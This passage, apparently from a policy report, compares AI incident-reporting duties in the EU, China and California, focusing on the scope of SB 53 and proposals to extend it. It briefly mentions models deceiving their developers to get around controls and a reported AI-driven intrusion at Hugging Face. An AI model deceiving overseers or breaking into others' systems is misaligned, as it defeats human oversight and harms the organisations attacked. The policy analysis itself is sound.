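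The European AI Office is much better placed than the public to check all this. It receives the full reports on each model, except for anything national security laws require a company to remove, while the public may see only a summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could demand information, get access to models or order recalls.

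China's rules focus more on correcting the model. The Future of Life Institute notes that measures from 2023 require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report misuse to the authorities.

### California's narrower duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies to report incidents but not to use them in risk assessment or testing. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

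The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, three of them require actual harm, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. One of the three is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, except when the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

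None of the invented provider's 308 recorded cases would normally meet this definition. Neither would an automated intrusion that cost a company $10 million, or a thousand blocked attempts. The state's records will therefore contain very few attempts, even though attempts could give it the earliest warning.

SB 53 can indirectly connect incidents with testing. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, respond to critical safety incidents and decide when to update the framework. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to run new tests after every serious misuse case, California could enforce that promise, but a company without such a promise has no equivalent duty.

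Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the Hugging Face break-in serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). Under its proposal, developers would monitor these models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information.

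In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state go further by expanding incident reporting and requiring independent safety tests throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Ziosi (2026) also argues in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

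The reports that companies file under SB 53 are confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming those involved. The first summary may contain few incidents or none, but that would be weak evidence that misuse is rare, because the law doesn't cover most misuse.

A broader duty would still depend on what developers notice. SB 53 already lets members of the public, including victims such as Hugging Face, report incidents to the state. However, the office has to review only the reports that developers submit, and can choose whether to review the others.
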